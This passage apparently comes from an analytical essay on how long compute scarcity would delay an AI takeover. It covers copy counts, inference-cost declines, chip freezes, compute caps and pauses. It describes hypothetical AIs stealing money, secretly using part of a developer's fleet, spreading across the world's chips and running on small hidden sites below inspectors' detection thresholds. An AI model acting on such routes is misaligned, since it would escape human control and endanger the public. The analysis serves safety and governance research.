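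Their data also show how much the wait depends on the ability. On the AIME mathematics questions, a model that cost 10 cents to run did about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier. But on GPQA Diamond, the best score below a fixed price had stopped rising. An AI on a fixed budget might therefore be able to run many copies for one part of its plan years before it could do so for another.

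New abilities also become cheaper fastest at first, which a constant rate doesn't capture. Roodman and Bye found yearly declines of 75-fold and 4.7-fold. If the decline slows evenly from the first rate to the second over two years and then stays there, a tenfold gap closes in seven months and a 1,000-fold gap in 2.7 years. A million-fold gap takes 7.1 years, longer than at a constant tenfold rate.

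Rising chip rents could make the wait much longer. If rents kept rising 48 percent a year, a 1,000-fold gap would take almost ten years to close, even if efficiency tripled every year. But rents would have to increase about 46-fold over that time, which is hard to believe while manufacturers are expanding chip supply so quickly.

The AI's budget could also grow. If its earnings rose tenfold a year while prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would close the 1,000-fold gap in 1.5 to 1.8 years. At first, earning and stealing money might matter more than efficiency gains, although a larger budget would make the AI easier to notice.

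Someone who can afford only one gaming graphics card would wait 6 to 12 months for a first copy, based on the lag Epoch AI measured. Epoch AI had previously estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. Osman's forecast of about 18 months is longer, but AI Engineer (2026) reports that he considers it conservative. None of these figures covers the time needed to assemble thousands of copies that could work together on a long project.

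### Most of the world's chips

At half an H100 per copy, the chips running at the end of 2025 could run 24 to 32 million copies, more than enough to match a state's skilled workforce. If each copy needed a thousand times as much compute, they could run 24,000 to 32,000. Reaching 3 million would then take about two years if the number of copies grew tenfold a year, or almost four if efficiency did not improve.

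In his comments on *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes proposed a method that gives much higher starting numbers. He would divide all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 operations a second, his estimate for the human brain. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the data-centre chips running at the end of 2025 could supply 48 to 64 million copies by this method. Scarcity would then give no protection against the routes to takeover that need expert-level copies, except perhaps the one that needs a fully self-sufficient population, which would probably have to wait for robots anyway. However, Byrnes doesn't expect AGI to be a language model, so his figure may not apply to the systems developers are building now.

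An AI would not start with access to most of these chips. It would have to spread to them, or other groups would have to build their own versions. Meanwhile, the number of copies the chips could run would keep growing, so the wait for access overlaps with the wait for enough capacity. If spreading takes six months and reaching enough capacity takes two years, the window is two years, not two and a half.

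Imitation could make the spread quick, since Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for open-weight models. But if other groups' copies pursued different aims, scarcity could still protect against a single hostile AI after the world had enough chips to run a threatening number of copies.

### Published estimates

No published forecast appears to estimate directly how long scarcity would give protection. Byrnes comes closest, expecting only an "interesting few-month period of containment" if a government or company kept an AGI on its own hardware. After that, copies would run on most of the world's chips, unless the developer had used the time to do something decisive. He gives no calculation, and his estimate is for how long the AI stays on its developer's chips, which might already be able to run enough copies to be dangerous.

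In his essay for Forethought, Ord does not say how long human-level AI would cost more than human labour. Once the AI no longer cost more, companies would have a reason to run it in large numbers, but that alone would not mean a takeover could succeed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth scenarios imply that large shortfalls would last several years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they project that AI research effort will grow at least 12-fold a year over the coming decade, or at least 50-fold if AI speeds up its own improvement. At those rates, a 1,000-fold shortfall would close in at most 2.8 or 1.8 years, respectively. In their conservative scenario of fivefold growth, the same shortfall would last 4.3 years, and even a million-fold shortfall would close within a decade. Research effort can also rise because each AI becomes more capable, so the number of copies might grow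 more slowly than research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that most of a decade's growth could come in a short burst, which would make estimates based on an average rate unreliable.

One estimate would make the windows much shorter. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability might fall 60-fold a year. If inference efficiency also improved 60-fold a year, and chip capacity grew 3.4-fold, even a million-fold shortfall would close in 2.6 years. But training compute has become a poorer guide to total cost, as noted in the discussion under the post, because reasoning models can use much more inference without a matching increase in training. The 60-fold figure should therefore not replace the measured declines in inference cost.

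### The case for a long window

A long window is most plausible if the AI is barely affordable at first, can use only a few chips and needs millions of copies. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. He suggests someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a few especially important tasks, though many methods stop improving long before that.

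Suppose a new ability needs 10,000 times the half-H100 rate, or 5,000 H100-equivalents per copy. An AI with 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run three copies. If it needed 3 million copies, it would be short by a factor of almost 900,000. If fleet growth and efficiency gains together increased capacity 12-fold a year, the protection would last 5.5 years. If the fleet grew fourfold a year but efficiency did not improve, it would last almost ten years.

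The window for a developer's fleet cannot be much longer at 12-fold annual growth, however expensive the AI is. The ability exists only once the developer can run at least one copy, so N₀ cannot be far below 1. Growing from one copy to 3,000 takes 3.2 years, and reaching 3 million takes six. The first copy might run at a tenth of human speed, which would add about 11 months. A longer window requires slower growth or a higher threatening count.

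Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid such a small start, since they usually design models to serve many customers at once. Two months after releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI already had enough chips for about 7 million digital workers. The expensive version of o3 shows that a developer can demonstrate an ability long before being able to offer it widely, but most models have not reached the market this way.

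### The case for no window

If a single copy is capable enough to take over, scarcity gives no period of protection, because the ability doesn't exist until that copy runs. The same is true if an AI needs a few thousand copies running inside a large developer, unless each copy is extremely expensive to run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run at least 3,000 copies unless each needed more than 567 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $1,750 an hour at November's rental prices.

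Ord estimates that a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. An AI that costs the same could use about 39 H100-equivalents per copy, and OpenAI's fleet could run 44,000 copies. So by the time an AI can compete with engineers on price, a developer of that size can run far more copies than it needs to match its research staff. Scarcity could still delay an attempt that needed 3 million copies, but only by about 1.7 years on the developer's chips, or about a year on most of the world's chips.

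A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* similarly argued that the tasks models do today cost so little that, if they were catastrophically dangerous, the amount of inference they used would hardly matter. The commenter thought models were still far from being that dangerous. A dangerous ability that appears through much longer reasoning could cost far more, but a developer might accept that cost for its most valuable research and run thousands of copies before the AI was cheap enough to sell.

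## Could limits on chips or research make scarcity last longer?

A war, a treaty or a fall in investment could slow the growth in chips, or the efficiency gains that let more copies of an AI run on them. A 1,000-fold shortfall, which would otherwise close in about three years, would then last longer.

### If progress stops near human level

The AI safety course project that estimated how many copies could run in 2030 described an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches roughly human level and then stops improving for some years. It gave five possible causes. Current methods might plateau at about that level. Governments might halt development, since an AI that can do any professional's job would alarm politicians more than earlier systems did. A war between China and Taiwan might cut off the chip supply. Companies might keep their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. The next training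 run might also take a long time to fund and prepare.

While no better model arrives, the danger depends mainly on how many copies of the existing one can run. A war that halted chip production in Taiwan would make that number depend mainly on the chips already in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

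The other causes might not limit the number of copies. If progress plateaus, factories still make chips and engineers still find ways to run the model with less compute, so the number of copies can keep growing about tenfold a year. That growth would continue under a government pause unless the pause also covered chips and efficiency research.

### What a freeze does to a 1,000-fold shortfall

The table applies the window formula to a shortfall of 1,000. "Half speed" means half the logarithmic growth rate, so progress that used to take one year takes two. For algorithms, growth slows from threefold a year to √3, or about 1.7-fold.

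| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms at half speed | No algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| Chip growth at half speed | 4.0 years | 5.9 years | 11.3 years |
| No new chips | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | No end |

Stopping only one kind of growth roughly doubles the window. Scarcity becomes permanent only if both stop.

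The 6.3-year estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody knows the pace of efficiency gains well. Tadepalli's range for that pace, 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year, gives a window of 3.4 to 17 years. Wear matters less, since the window would lengthen only to about seven years if a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them.

A later freeze on chips extends scarcity by less. If chip supply stops a year after the dangerous AI appears, the number of copies has already grown tenfold, and the whole period of scarcity lasts 5.2 years.

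A freeze also makes no difference if the AI already has enough chips. Suppose an AI secretly uses 1 percent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and needs 3,000 copies to match a laboratory's staff. If each copy takes 500 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's fleet would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, freezing the fleet extends the shortage from 1.8 years to 4.1. If each copy takes half an H100, the AI can run all 3,000 copies on the first day.

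### Does research slow down when chips do?

The 6.3-year figure assumes that researchers would improve algorithms just as fast without any new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency in training, E is the computing that researchers use for experiments, and β captures how much harder ideas become to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles in proportion to the growth rate of E, so if one halves, the other halves too.

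If the same held for inference, the 12.6-year case would describe a world with no new chips, in which companies kept experimental computing growing at half its old rate by taking chips from customers. They could not do that for long. If experiments began with a tenth of the chips and their computing had been growing 3.4-fold a year, half-speed growth would require all the chips in less than four years.

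After that, E would stop growing and progress would slow even more. With β equal to 1, efficiency would rise by a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying. Algorithms that start out improving at a rate of threefold a year would be 12 times as efficient after ten years, compared with 59,000 times if that rate had held.

That is probably too pessimistic about research without new chips, because the model leaves out human and AI labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version that includes it. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing a weight of 0.45. With those weights, if both had been growing equally fast and only computing stopped growing, 55 percent of the old growth rate would remain. Algorithms would then improve about 1.8-fold a year and the window would last 11.4 years, provided that better AI researchers kept labour growing.

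Evidence on how many chips researchers need is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed on a single machine with eight much older chips. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale. The hardware capacity used for these innovations has also roughly doubled each year. If that trend continues, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s in 2028.

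An idea that researchers find using a few chips may still need many chips to bring large efficiency gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the design they replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. If training runs stopped growing, researchers could still develop new ideas on small machines but would lose much of the efficiency gain.

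If the stock of chips were fixed, developers might also look for different kinds of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may work better at large scale because developers were scaling up while they searched for them. Developers who couldn't scale up would have more reason to look for ideas that suit the chips they had.

All of this evidence concerns training. Some inference savings, such as better software for filling batches, don't need a larger training run, so a freeze would probably slow them less. Distillation, however, does need chips for training. I would therefore read the table's bottom row somewhere to the right of 6.3 years, but nobody has measured how far.

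### Why a fixed cap grows weaker

Governments could also limit computing on purpose. Most proposals cap training, because it takes far more chips than running a model and is easier to detect. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

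As training becomes more efficient, a fixed cap on computing allows more capable models. If the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations can achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start, which is close to Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. After a little over four years, a run small enough to need no approval would match one that the agreement originally banned.

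At that pace, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors have to monitor more and more computing, or a great deal of it from the beginning.

Limits on running an AI weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100-equivalents can run 32 copies of an AI that needs half an H100 per copy. If efficiency triples every year, they can run 864 copies after three years. At that rate, an AI that initially needed 500 H100-equivalents per copy to run at human speed could do so on an unmonitored site of that size after a little over three years.

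Governments could lower the caps to keep up with efficiency gains. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included an article saying that its thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improved. The EU's AI Act sets thresholds for training compute, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update them without a vote of the full Parliament. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

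But lower caps soon become hard to enforce. To keep an unmonitored site from running more copies over time, the 16-H100 limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could already run 2,000 copies if each copy needs half an H100.

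Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, either by detecting forbidden work or by checking that chips ran only approved models. They would have to find even small clusters. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no government could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

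### Restricting efficiency research

If caps weaken because algorithms improve, governments could try to stop the improvement. Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. The MIRI draft would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and work that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

The rules cover inference less clearly. *Article VIII*, another version of the draft's research rules, includes improvements to the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would cover a new model designed to run on less compute. But it applies to methods for creating models, and the 2025 draft's definition of those methods excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. Better batching software might therefore remain legal, although according to the 2025 draft's notes, a ban must cover advances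 in inference algorithms.

Enforcement would focus more on people than on machines. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A group that small could be monitored, but tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small group with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse inspections, and governments could hide their own programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

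Efficiency research is harder to separate from ordinary business than training giant models is. Every company that hosts a model has a reason to serve more customers with the same chips, and those customers benefit from lower prices. Barnett's 2025 paper says that restrictions would delay AI's benefits along with its risks, but that the trade is probably worthwhile. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the ban narrow, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A narrow ban would delay fewer benefits, but it would also allow more of the savings in c.

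### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause that delays dangerous AI without limiting chips can shorten the period of compute scarcity it is meant to protect. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the deal postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the world's chip capacity only doubled every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold over those ten years. An AI that would have faced a 1,000-fold shortfall in 2030 would face none in 2040, even if nobody had made it more efficient. But people would have ten more years to prepare, which may well be worth more than the lost scarcity.

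*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that pauses while its computing power keeps growing, which lets it catch up afterwards. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the company's accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total risk. These results assume that the risk from advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If a rapid catch-up is disproportionately dangerous, or if the company's existing model becomes more dangerous as its copies multiply, pausing looks worse.

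Limiting chip production is a direct way to try to make scarcity last longer. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China cap the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing enough for replacements and modest expansion. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, instead provides for destroying chips built after the deal if the deal collapses. That would leave fewer chips for a renewed race, but until they were destroyed, those chips could still run copies of any dangerous AI that already existed.
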